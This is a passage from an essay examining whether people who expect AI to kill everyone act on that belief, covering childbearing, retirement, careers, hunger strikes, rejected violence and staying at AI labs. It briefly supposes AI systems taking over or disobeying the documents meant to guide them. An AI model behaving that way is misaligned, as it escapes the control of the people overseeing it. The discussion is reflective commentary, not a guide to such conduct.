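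David Krueger's reason for choosing not to have children is less clear. Ημέρα reports the decision alongside other ways his fears have shaped his life, while Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* mentions only major personal decisions. Neither gives his reason. In interviews for Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he called the end of humanity "more likely than not" on the current trajectory. He also says he has devoted his life to preventing it, so he may have decided against children because he had no time for them rather than because he thought their lives would be too short.

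Julia Wise, who is married to Jeff Kaufman, already had three children when she defended having children in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Futureproofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025) reports that the children were 4, 9 and 11 in October 2025, and that the couple had grown more concerned about their children's future as AI sped up. Her essay therefore doesn't show whether she would start a family today. Whether a child counts as evidence against a parent's sincerity depends on whether the parent held the belief before having the child.

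Wise has made smaller changes that an outsider could miss. Her children still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they would be no happier at home. But she tries to live as though life might be short, by hugging more and travelling more, even when it means the children miss lessons.

Nikola Jurkovic argues in *Mourning a life without AI* (2025) that the usual plan of school, work, children and retirement is "no longer valid". His blog's subtitle said that he wouldn't get to raise a family because of AI. A commenter told him to write that he didn't want to, since he would very probably manage it if he tried. They mainly disagreed about the risk. Jurkovic put his p(doom) at about two-thirds, with more than half of the danger to a family falling within 19 years, while the commenter thought there was well under a 1% chance of AI killing his family within 20 years.

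On Jurkovic's figures, a child born now would still have at least a one-in-three chance of surviving AI to reach adulthood. He was counting only families in which the children reach 18. Someone defended his wording by arguing that a couple whose genes meant their child would probably die at three could reasonably say that they can't have children.

### How many years a child could expect

The number of years a child can expect depends on how long the danger lasts as well as how great it is. Suppose a child would otherwise live to exactly 80. Let q be the chance that humanity survives a decade of danger. If the danger is the same throughout that decade, the annual rate is h = −ln(q)/10. The child's expected years of life are then

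(1 − q^8) / h if the danger lasts all 80 years, and

(1 − q) / h + 70q if it ends after the first ten.

In the second formula, 70q is the chance of surviving the dangerous decade multiplied by the 70 years that would follow.

| Chance of extinction per decade | Expected years if the danger persists | Chance of reaching 18 | Expected years if it ends after ten years | Chance of reaching 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
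| 10% | 54 | 83% | 72 | 90% |
| 20% | 37 | 67% | 65 | 80% |
| 50% | 14 | 29% | 42 | 50% |

A child who faces a 20% risk of death every decade has fewer expected years than one who faces a 50% risk for a single decade, after which the danger ends, but has a better chance of growing up. Two parents could therefore disagree about which prospect is worse if one cares more about the length of the child's life and the other about the child reaching adulthood. The averages also hide how much lifespans vary. In the second case the average is 42 years, but half the children die before they are ten and the rest live to 80.

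Many people who fear superintelligence expect a crisis that humanity either survives or doesn't, so the case where the danger ends may be closer to their view. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%. At exactly 10%, a newborn could expect to live about 72 years on average, so a critic who thinks a 10% risk rules out parenthood has to say that 72 years is too few. Nate Soares puts the chance of extinction at more than 50%. At exactly 50%, the average is about 42 years. If AI went well and cured most diseases, people might live far beyond 80.

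### Whether a short life is worth starting

Wise thinks a reasonably happy person is better off having a short life than never being born. Most children seem to her to be having a good time by about age one, so she thinks another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worthwhile for her own children. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer.

Her evidence for this is thin. She admits that there isn't good data on children's happiness, and a commenter pointed out that other researchers dispute the finding she relies on, that people are happiest at the beginning and end of life. A child is also unlikely to tell her mother that she would rather not exist.

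A deeper objection is that a child who is never born misses nothing, while a child who dies at eight loses a life she wanted to keep. In a comment on Jurkovic's post, an antinatalist (someone who thinks it is wrong to create people) imagined a child learning that her parents had never expected her to have a first kiss, and feeling that they had played a cruel joke on her. Another commenter replied that they would still have wanted to be born even if their parents had known their child would die at ten.

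An antinatalist would advise against having children even if AI posed no danger, so antinatalism can't show that a high p(doom) should change anyone's decision. A critic needs a narrower view, in which long lives are worth starting and short ones aren't. The critic then has to say how short is too short, and whether to have a child who is equally likely to have a long life or a short one. Reasonable people will choose different thresholds, so whether someone has a baby may be better evidence of her threshold than of her p(doom).

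Wise's argument assumes that the worst outcome is an early death, and she says she hasn't properly thought through what follows if AI might instead keep people alive in misery. A parent who takes that possibility seriously could refuse to have children even at a low probability, because the bad years might be far worse than the good years are good. Someone whose p(doom) mostly describes humans losing power but living comfortably has little reason to hesitate.

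Other people point out that historically about half of all children died before they were 15. If a 50% chance of losing a child were a sufficient reason not to have one, hardly anybody should have had children before modern medicine. People don't take an eighteenth-century mother's large family as evidence that she didn't believe smallpox might kill her children.

One objection is that smallpox didn't usually kill all of a family's children at once. If a couple had six children, each with an independent 50% chance of growing up, they could expect three to survive, and the chance of losing all six was only 1.6%. With a 50% chance of extinction, the expected number of survivors is also three, but the chance of losing all six is 50%. Parents in the past also had little reliable contraception and no safer century to wait for. Their example shows that people can knowingly raise children in great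 danger, but it is a poor guide to what someone with a real choice should do.

### Time taken from work on the risk

Some people forgo children because they want to spend the time preventing the catastrophe. Rob Price's feature for Business Insider describes an AI safety researcher, given the pseudonym Henry, who saw about a 50% chance that AI would threaten all of humanity within a few years. He had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work, and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. He was also building a shelter against engineered diseases, with three years of food, for himself and his family. His decision makes sense if he thinks the danger is real and that his extra hours might reduce it, even if he thinks a child's life would be worth living however short it was.

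Mowshowitz, whose own estimate of the risk is about 70%, told readers in 2023 that children were worth having even if the world then ended. He argued that people can do only so much creative work in a day, and that children give their parents something to protect. He could think of only a handful of people whose work on AI might be important enough to change that advice.

Wise is less sure that people can have children without getting less work done. She doubts theories that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers, and suggests spending a lot on childcare as a compromise. She considers it equally legitimate to put the work first or to make a major personal decision that leaves less time for it. But she believes it would be corrosive if people in a field came to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication.

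Such a norm would also make childlessness weaker evidence of belief. If colleagues admire people who give up a family to save the world, someone who only wants admiration has a reason to give one up too. That would still be a large sacrifice to make for admiration, but a much smaller one for somebody who never wanted children.

Having a child may also change what a parent believes. In a 2021 LessWrong debate about children and existential risk, one argument against having children was that it can commit people to the view that the world changes slowly. A father who has planned 18 years of school and holidays has a motive to think those years will happen. Someone who has decided against having children because of AI has a motive to keep her estimate of the risk high, since otherwise she would have made the sacrifice for nothing. So even if researchers without children turned out to have higher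 p(doom)s, their beliefs wouldn't necessarily have caused their decisions.

### Very short timelines and waiting

Parents do much of the hardest work in the first few years, and many of the rewards come later. A contributor to the 2022 thread thought this gave someone who expects disaster in two years a good reason not to spend that time pregnant or looking after an infant.

A rough calculation with invented values suggests that even a 50% chance of extinction within ten years isn't high enough for this argument to work by itself. Suppose each of the first two years makes a mother worse off by 1, and each later year until the child is 18 makes her better off by 0.5. If the risk is a steady 50% per decade, she should expect a loss of about 1.9 followed by a gain of about 4.2, so having the child is still worthwhile for her. If the risk is 50% every two years, she should expect a loss of about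 1.4 and a gain of only 0.7, which leaves her worse off overall.

Waiting to see what happens before having children can make sense at much lower levels of risk. One commenter on Jurkovic's post looked forward to becoming a parent after superintelligence had arrived and made the world safe. A 25-year-old who expects to know within ten years whether AI will cause a disaster gives up little by waiting, and may avoid bringing a child into one. If she expects the danger to stay the same for 80 years, she would be ten years older after waiting and would have learned almost nothing from a decade without a disaster.

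Many people can't wait that long. *Would you have a baby in 2024?*, a question on LessWrong, asks what to do if waiting several years isn't an option. A woman of 40 who puts off a pregnancy until 2036 has in practice probably decided against it, unless frozen eggs or better medicine make a later pregnancy possible. If AI then turns out to be harmless, she can't make up the loss, whereas someone who skipped pension contributions could perhaps do so by working a few years longer. Her decision is also better evidence of belief than a 25-year-old's, because she gives up more by waiting.

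The same post quotes Yudkowsky asking when the last child who would ever be employable at intellectual work was born, and suggesting 2016 or 2020. Someone might decide against having children because they would be unemployable, even while expecting that they would live long lives. A childless researcher who expects advanced AI soon therefore doesn't necessarily expect it to kill anyone.

### The comparison with climate change

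People had much the same argument about climate change, and researchers have asked about it in surveys. Slashdot's *Is It Ethical to Have Children in the Face of Climate Change?* quotes a 2024 Pew survey of American adults under 50 who didn't plan to have children, 26% of whom named concern about the environment, including climate change, as a major factor. Among childless people over 50, 6% gave that reason, but they were mostly looking back on decisions they had made before climate change was so prominent. Both figures are for people without children or plans for them, so they don't show how many births the worry prevented.

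There seem to be no systematic data of this kind on AI. The evidence consists of a few people's accounts of their own decisions, and most of these people are well known or unusually willing to discuss their lives online. These accounts can't show whether people with a high p(doom) have fewer children than similar people without one.

Scott Alexander's *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* (2021) argues that climate change will be very bad but won't kill everyone. He allows for a 1% chance that the experts are wrong and the planet becomes uninhabitable, but he considers that risk acceptable. He says parents during the Cold War faced at least as much danger from nuclear weapons, and he is grateful that his own parents had him anyway.

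Everyone who can be grateful for that gamble lives in a world where it turned out well, so their gratitude is a biased guide. The argument also applies only to risks well below 50%. In a follow-up post, Alexander accepted that believing the world is doomed and will end horribly does sound like a good reason not to have children.

His other main argument is that worried people should have children because the next generation will need climate scientists and voters who care about the problem. This hardly applies to someone who expects superintelligence within ten years, since a baby born in 2026 would still be in primary school when it arrived. The most common moral argument against having children because of climate change is that an extra person adds to carbon emissions. That argument doesn't apply to AI either, because having a baby does nothing to bring superintelligence closer.

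Some of Alexander's readers said that nobody really gives up children because of the climate, and that it is a convenient excuse for avoiding the responsibility. This is the opposite of the accusation people make about AI. Alexander replied that many people become vegetarian on principle, so it isn't hard to believe that others would make a large sacrifice for the climate. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Against anti-natalism* says that people who don't want children don't need climate change to justify it. But people who remain childless often have to explain themselves, and a threat to the whole world is a more respectable explanation than not wanting to look after a baby.

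A fairer test than either accusation would be to ask people in their twenties how many children they want and what their p(doom) is, and again every few years. If those whose estimates rose fell further short of the number of children they had planned than friends whose estimates stayed the same, that would be reasonable evidence that the belief affected how they lived.

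## Choosing a career and taking political action

A person's work might change the chance that AI kills everyone, whereas saving for a pension or having a baby doesn't. Someone who expects a catastrophe can research AI safety, work on policy or campaign to halt AI development, so a critic can reasonably look for signs of belief in her career. But a high p(doom) alone doesn't give her a reason to change jobs.

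Suppose a thousand extra people working on AI safety would together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, or one in 100,000 each. With eight billion people alive, each worker would save 80,000 lives in expectation, which is an enormous amount of good for one career. But her own chance of survival would improve by only one in 100,000. If she would pay about $100 to avoid a risk that small, she has no selfish reason to take a large pay cut.

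The case for changing career to work on AI risk depends on how much a person's work would reduce the risk, not on her P(doom), the probability she gives to catastrophe. Someone who puts that probability at 10% and thinks the problem is solvable has more reason to switch than someone who puts it at 99% and thinks the problem is hopeless. A person who stays in her old job may therefore still expect the catastrophe. She may doubt that she can help, or may not care enough about strangers to make sacrifices for them.

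### Who has changed career

Some people say they have changed their working lives. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person whose timelines had shortened by about 20 years within a few months says they moved their career to AI. Another dropped projects on group rationality because they seemed too slow to matter. A third spends two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work while their wife and child are in Boston, and would probably settle in Boston if their timelines were still 30 years, as they were in 2019. The thread asked people how their lives had changed, so those with nothing to report had little reason to reply.

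Counts of people working on AI safety are rough. By one count, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and campaigning. That count leaves out many university researchers and includes people who worry about lesser harms than extinction. A similar count in 2022 gave about 400. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred, but she based her estimate on staffing at the AI companies.

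The AI safety field has grown since 2022, but that growth doesn't show what share of believers have joined it. The number of jobs also depends on how much money donors and companies provide. Most AI researchers don't work on safety, even though the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey put the risk at 10%.

### What a safety job costs

Leaving a well-paid job to work on AI safety could be a costly signal, an act too expensive for most people who don't hold the belief it expresses. Whether it is depends on what the person would otherwise have earned. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that a postdoc (a junior university researcher) earns around $50,000 a year, researchers at the leading labs about a million dollars, and a few stars more than $30 million. Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an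 average of $1.5 million in shares in 2025.

Safety work can also pay well. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 in its job advert *Member of Technical Staff*. Its *Careers* page says that base salaries are competitive with those at top AI labs and that METR matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary. Another advert describes METR's pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco area "excluding equity" (shares).

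Most of the sacrifice comes from giving up those shares. A researcher who turned down an average OpenAI package for the same salary at METR would give up about $1.5 million a year, but a postdoc who took METR's lowest advertised salary would earn five times as much as before. Knowing that someone works at METR is therefore not enough to tell whether they gave up money to work there.

David Krueger says he gave up enormous financial incentives, but it would help to know what offers he turned down. Henry's donations of a third of his income are easier to interpret, because a donor gets no salary in return. One person in the Forum thread donated to AI work for the first time after a long search that ruled out any organisation doing much to make AI more capable.

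### Whether the belief or the job came first

Safety work brings friends, status and a sense of purpose as well as a salary, and people who join for those reasons may acquire the belief afterwards. A programmer might join a safety organisation because it pays well and the problems are interesting, eat lunch every day with people who expect a catastrophe, and a year later think there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone. She could be sincere, but her career would not show that she had acted on the belief.

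An AI safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could test whether belief leads people into the field, the work produces the belief, or both. It would ask all applicants for their p(doom) before choosing, draw lots among the equally qualified, and ask both winners and losers again a year later. If belief leads people into the field, applicants should start with higher estimates than similar people who didn't apply. If the work produces the belief, the winners' estimates should rise more than the losers'. For example, if both groups started at an average of 20%, and a year later the winners were at 35% and the losers were still at 20%, the fellowship would have caused most or all of the difference.

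The winners might have learned more about AI, so the fellowship should also assign them to teams at random. If newcomers became more worried on gloomy teams and less worried on hopeful ones, their colleagues would probably be influencing them more than the evidence was. Both effects could be real, since people who already worry a little may be the most likely to apply. There seem to be no published results from an experiment like this.

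### Students who left university

In August 2025 Forbes reported that students were leaving Harvard and MIT because of AI. In *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Landymore retells the case of Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023. She feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or surpasses human intelligence, might kill her before she graduated. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return.

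Blair had gone to MIT hoping to meet other people who wanted to make AI safe, and apparently she was disappointed. So her concern seems to have come before her job, though the disappointment gave her another reason to leave. She left in 2024, according to *No Fate But What We Make*, a personal blog post on elmerdata.ai about the same report. A four-year degree would have taken her about three more years. Even at a steady 50% risk per decade, she would have had about an 81% chance of surviving until graduation. Fear of dying before then would therefore be a weak reason to leave unless she expected the danger very soon, and wanting to spend those three years reducing the risk would be a stronger one.

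Nikola Jurkovic gave Forbes a reason for leaving college that doesn't depend on AI killing anyone. He thought AI might automate the whole economy in five or six years, so each year at college would take a year from an already short career. Two more years of study would take at least a third of a career that short, but only 5% of a 40-year one. A student who leaves for this reason is acting on her beliefs about how soon AI will automate work, and she may see no chance that it will kill everyone. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely. If he is right, she will have given up her degree for nothing, though she may be able to go back.

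The blog post calls the departures a "rare dropout wave" but names only Blair and Adam Kaufman, who left Harvard to work on deceptive behaviour by AI at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. It also cites a survey in which half of Harvard undergraduates thought extinction from AI was as urgent a risk as pandemics or nuclear war. Nearly all of those students must have stayed at university. They may have decided that a degree would be useful if nothing terrible happened, and that they had no better way to help.

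### When plans stay the same

One reply in the Forum thread shows that someone can be afraid of AI without changing careers, so a critic who looks only at their job can miss how the belief has affected them. The writer compared their prognosis to having a cancer that people often survive, and said the worry had made their insomnia worse for months. They kept their career mainly because they didn't think there was "anything very useful" they could do, but they were more open to a job in AI governance than before.

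Someone who wants to help may also have good reason to wait. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that longer timelines give people more time to gather resources and understand the problem before the critical period. It still argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve the most if timelines are two to ten years.

Imagine a doctoral student who could do one unit of useful work by leaving now, or k units by finishing first, provided AI doesn't arrive before she has finished. If s is the chance that it does, she should stay when

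(1 − s) × k > 1, or equivalently s < 1 − 1/k.

If finishing her thesis would make a student three times as useful, she should stay unless she thinks AI is more than two-thirds likely to arrive before she finishes. She could therefore think AI will probably arrive first and still be right to stay.

Another argument for leaving life plans alone is that the risk is probably lower than it sounds. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 10%, and says he could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Broad forecasts about technology have a poor record, and even charity programmes with strong evidence often fail in a new setting. A cautious person might therefore divide Ord's figure by five and get 2%. Over a lifetime, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a car crash, a 1.5% chance of dying from an opioid overdose and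 a 14% chance of dying from cancer. People wear seat belts and go for cancer screening, but few choose a career because of these risks.

This is mostly an argument for a lower p(doom), so it doesn't help someone who still says 40%. Even a 2% risk to everyone would justify a lot of work by some people, just as society needs cancer researchers even though most people who might get cancer don't need to become one.

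Critics sometimes ask why believers aren't building shelters. Kokotajlo answers that a shelter would be useless in most of the outcomes he expects. This is a good reason, but an unlikely benefit can still be worth paying for. Someone who values her life at $10 million should spend $50,000 on a shelter if it has more than a 0.5% chance of saving her. If her p(doom) is 50%, the shelter needs to work in only one catastrophe in a hundred. To decline it, she would have to think that the chance was lower than that, that life afterwards wouldn't be worth much, or that the money would do more good spent on prevention. Henry's shelter was for engineered diseases, one of the few dangers that a sealed room and stored food might protect against, so he and Kokotajlo needn't disagree about how likely doom is.

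Some decisions would be harder to explain. Suppose an engineer puts the risk at 40% and says that safety research would reduce it and that she wants to help. If she turned down a suitable safety job in the same city at the same pay, a critic could fairly ask what she meant by those statements.

### Protest

Political action is open to people who can't do technical research. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes two groups that campaign against advanced AI. Pause AI, which began in the Netherlands in May 2023, organises legal protests and lobbies politicians. Holly Elmore, who runs its separate American organisation, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on the welfare of wild animals. Stop AI's founders belonged to Pause AI until Elmore threw them out for wanting to commit civil disobedience.

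One of them, Guido Reichstadter, stopped eating on 1 September 2025 and sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, as The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. "Let us act as if this emergency is real," he wrote. He wanted Anthropic to stop developing the technology and work for an international halt, and he wanted Dario Amodei to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives.

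Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi says he is there "because we are in an emergency". He wanted DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did too. He stopped on the advice of two doctors after he fainted, while the other two strikers continued.

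Going two weeks without food is strong evidence that Reichstadter cares about the danger, but it doesn't reveal his p(doom). He also fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency, and later that year he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He seems readier than most people to take drastic action for a cause, so someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than he does might only write to a politician.

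### The argument from the absence of violence

The critics who said that a sincere believer would be bombing data centres have a serious argument. If a few hundred people were about to release a virus with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and the authorities did nothing, many of us would think it justified to stop them by force. People with a high p(doom) describe the AI companies in similar terms, yet almost all of them write essays, do research or hold up signs. A critic might add that only one Pizzagate believer, the man who stormed the restaurant, took the rumour literally.

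One reply is that violence wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. Goedecke notes that many researchers expect whoever builds it first to be able to stop everyone else. Someone who thinks this may fear that an attack on one company would only help a less careful rival. An act that doesn't lower the risk saves no lives in expectation, however many are at stake.

Violence would also damage the cause. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but ended up answering questions about the attack instead. The suspect had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public forum. The group said none of them explicitly called for violence and he had never been a member. But the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that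 apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people without explicitly calling for violence.

The most basic reply is still that such killing is wrong, however confident someone is in the prediction. Many people have been certain that they had to stop someone to save the world. If one in a hundred of them was right, a rule that let anyone who felt certain use violence would permit 99 mistaken attacks for every correct one, and all of the attackers would feel equally sure. A person can think her p(doom) of 90% is well founded and still refuse to make an exception for herself. Most people who accept force in extreme cases leave it to governments, and campaigners such as Elmore are asking governments to act.

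The critic's factual claim is also no longer quite true. Five months before the attack on Altman's home, callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says that it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. These cases don't show that peaceful believers are insincere. If one sincere believer in a thousand would turn to violence and no pretender would, an observer who is 70% confident that someone is sincere should become 69.98% confident after learning that the person is peaceful.

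## Working at an AI lab while believing AI could kill everyone

Critics find AI lab employees with a high p(doom) especially hard to believe, because these employees may be helping to cause the catastrophe they predict. In one week of September 2026, people who described much the same danger variously resigned from Anthropic, stayed there or joined OpenAI's board.

### A resignation and the replies to it

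Jacob Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself.

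*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but thought they had to be first because no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake.

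Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of over 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes both replies. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". None of the three announced they were leaving.

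On 9 September Paul Christiano said that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation also appointed him to the committee that oversees safety, and he will attend the company's board meetings without a vote. He did not become an employee, though some people described the move as joining OpenAI. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He must expect the yearly risk to rise, because if the first year passes safely, his figures leave a risk of about 11.5% over the following two, or nearly 6% a year.

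Christiano thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined OpenAI because he believes it could significantly reduce the risk if it acts well. He also advises the American government on AI, and joining means he has to give up any part in its evaluations of AI models.

Nobody could have predicted from these people's estimates which of them would leave. Christiano's 15% within three years is a higher risk per year than Hubinger's figure of over 10% within ten. But Christiano was estimating the chance of loss of control, after which he thinks most people could die, while Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies. Coxon gave no number, but told the BBC there was a "strong chance" that everybody could die in the immediate future unless progress slowed.

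Many people refused to believe that any of them meant it. Others accepted that Coxon was sincere but complained that he had offered no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but worried about what competitive pressure would lead it to do. These are fair reasons to doubt that his post would help a regulator, but they have little to do with whether he believed what he wrote.

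More than 100 million people saw Coxon's resignation post within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million views for a similar post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024 and about a million for one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg points out that people often repeat a claim because others are repeating it, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience did not make him more credible than Leike or Sharma.

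By November Coxon was unsure that he had been right to leave. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he told an audience at Stanford University that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. But he was still frightened of AI, and ten days later he warned of highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027.

### What the job costs the employee and everyone else

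The arithmetic of a safety career also applies to a job that increases the risk. Suppose one employee's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but if she values her own life at $10 million, the added risk to herself is equivalent to losing only $10.

A selfish person who fully believed this would take the job if it paid slightly more than her next best offer, while an altruist would refuse it. If the job paid $1 million more than the alternative, taking it would mean accepting $125 for each expected death. Most people would be appalled by that offer if they knew who would die, but a tiny increase in everyone's risk has no identifiable victims.

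An altruist could still take the job if she thought her work would lower the risk. Suppose she is 60% sure that it will lower the risk by one in a million, and thinks that otherwise it will raise the risk by the same amount. She can then expect to save 0.6 × 8,000 − 0.4 × 8,000, or 1,600 lives.

Staying at a lab is therefore weak evidence that an employee doesn't believe AI could kill everyone. Critics who say "you can't believe that, or you would quit" are usually treating a moral problem with staying as evidence about what the employee believes. She may well believe it, and if she does, she owes other people an explanation of why she still works there.

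Some employees can give that explanation more easily than others. Hubinger works on making AI safe, while Coxon's work made models more capable. Someone in Coxon's old job could say that the company needs good products to pay for its safety research, but would have to believe that this indirect benefit outweighed the direct effect of the work.

### Reasons for staying

A psychologist's article in Down To Earth gives the usual reasons for building AI despite the danger: AI could bring enormous benefits, researchers can't learn to make dangerous systems safe without building them, and if careful companies stopped, others would carry on.

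The argument from benefits is stronger for people who think humanity is in serious danger even without AI. Goedecke says that many AI researchers believe humans can survive in the long run only with a superintelligence's help. Someone might put the chance that we destroy ourselves by other means at 15%, and expect a well-behaved superintelligence to remove that danger. Building one would then look safer than not building it, even with a 10% risk that it kills everyone.

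The best objection is that most of the benefits can wait. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million people die who could have lived, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million in expectation, so delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk by more than 0.75 points. Nobody knows whether it would, but a person who puts the risk above 10% because researchers don't yet understand these systems ought to expect more time to help. An 80-year-old, who has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of dying within the year, may want to hurry for his own sake, but that doesn't entitle him to take the risk on behalf of everyone else.

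The second reason rests on a comparison between AI and a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without going to space. Safety researchers probably do learn more from the newest models than from old ones, but a company can study the models it already has without building stronger ones. Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the labs could stop developing one especially risky kind of system with almost no loss of revenue: agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few checks on what they do.

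Newport gives no figures for the lost revenue, and he assumes these agents are what Hubinger fears. But Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. He wrote about superintelligence, which Newport doesn't think such agents can become. Still, the need to study dangerous systems justifies a safety researcher's job much better than it justifies training the next, more powerful model.

The third reason is the race between companies. Suppose a superintelligence built by a careful company has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and one built by a careless company has a 30% chance. Employees who raise the careful company's chance of finishing first by one percentage point lower the overall risk by 0.1 points, which saves eight million lives in expectation. But if their progress also makes every company hurry, and the haste adds more than 0.1 points to the risk no matter which company wins,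 they raise the overall risk.

Employees at every lab can say that theirs is the careful one. If the staff of three rival labs all believe it, at least two of the three are wrong. If they all work harder for that reason, no lab becomes more likely to win, and all of them have less time for safety. Axios' *Scoop*, based on an interview with Coxon the day after he resigned, quotes him saying that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help justify pressing ahead.

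LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, compares a lab to a man whose project at home has a decent chance of blowing up the neighbourhood. The neighbours would not accept the excuse that somebody else might build the same thing, since they could stop everyone who tried. This is a good argument for laws and treaties, which a single employee can't pass but can support. If she says she works at a lab only because others would otherwise get there first, she should welcome rules that would stop all the labs at once. If she opposed any such rule, it would be much easier to accuse her of bad faith.

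### Carlsmith's decision to join

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is perhaps the fullest public defence of joining a lab. He wrote it in late 2025 as he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He says the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this.

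He doesn't think the benefits justify the risk of building superintelligence given what people now know. In his view, the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway. He thinks a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from trying. But no such ban exists, and it doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down on its own or that nobody who cares about safety should work there.

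Carlsmith took a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, including the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He acknowledges an argument that this work matters less than it seems, because most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such documents. He answers that a system that followed its instructions exactly might still cause a catastrophe, as King Midas suffered by getting exactly what he asked for. He also wanted to find out how the ideas about alignment he had developed from a distance would work in practice.

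His answers to people who think he should have stayed away vary in strength. Some say that the best way to slow AI development is from outside the companies. He replies that a lab can also help slow it, for example by publishing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Others complain that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, and he more or less says that he is willing to make this problem slightly worse. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like.

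### Pay and motivated reasoning

Self-interest can more easily bias people's judgement when they are unsure whether their work does good. In the earlier example, a woman who was 60% sure that her work lowered the risk could expect to save 1,600 lives. If she were only 45% sure, she should expect to cause 800 deaths. On a question this hard, a good salary and likeable colleagues could easily shift someone's judgement by 15 percentage points, and she might not notice the shift.

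The sums are large enough to worry about. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) says that most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. Carlsmith foresaw the difficulty and planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or withstand a fall in Anthropic's shares. He also negotiated the freedom to publish most of his writing without the company's approval, and hoped that if he concluded joining was a mistake, he would admit it and leave. These precautions are sensible, but he would still be the one judging whether joining was a mistake.

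Pay is a poor explanation for the high p(doom) itself. Someone getting rich from AI has a reason to think it is safe, so money should lower her estimate of the risk. Carlsmith had also published his worries years before Anthropic hired him. Marks's remark that senior staff are more worried is further evidence against pay as the explanation, since they presumably own more shares, but it is only his impression. The difference may also reflect who joined first, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company they presented as more concerned with safety.

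Money and friends at work both encourage an employee to think that her work helps, so an outsider has more reason to distrust that belief than her belief that AI is dangerous.

### Why executives are a harder case

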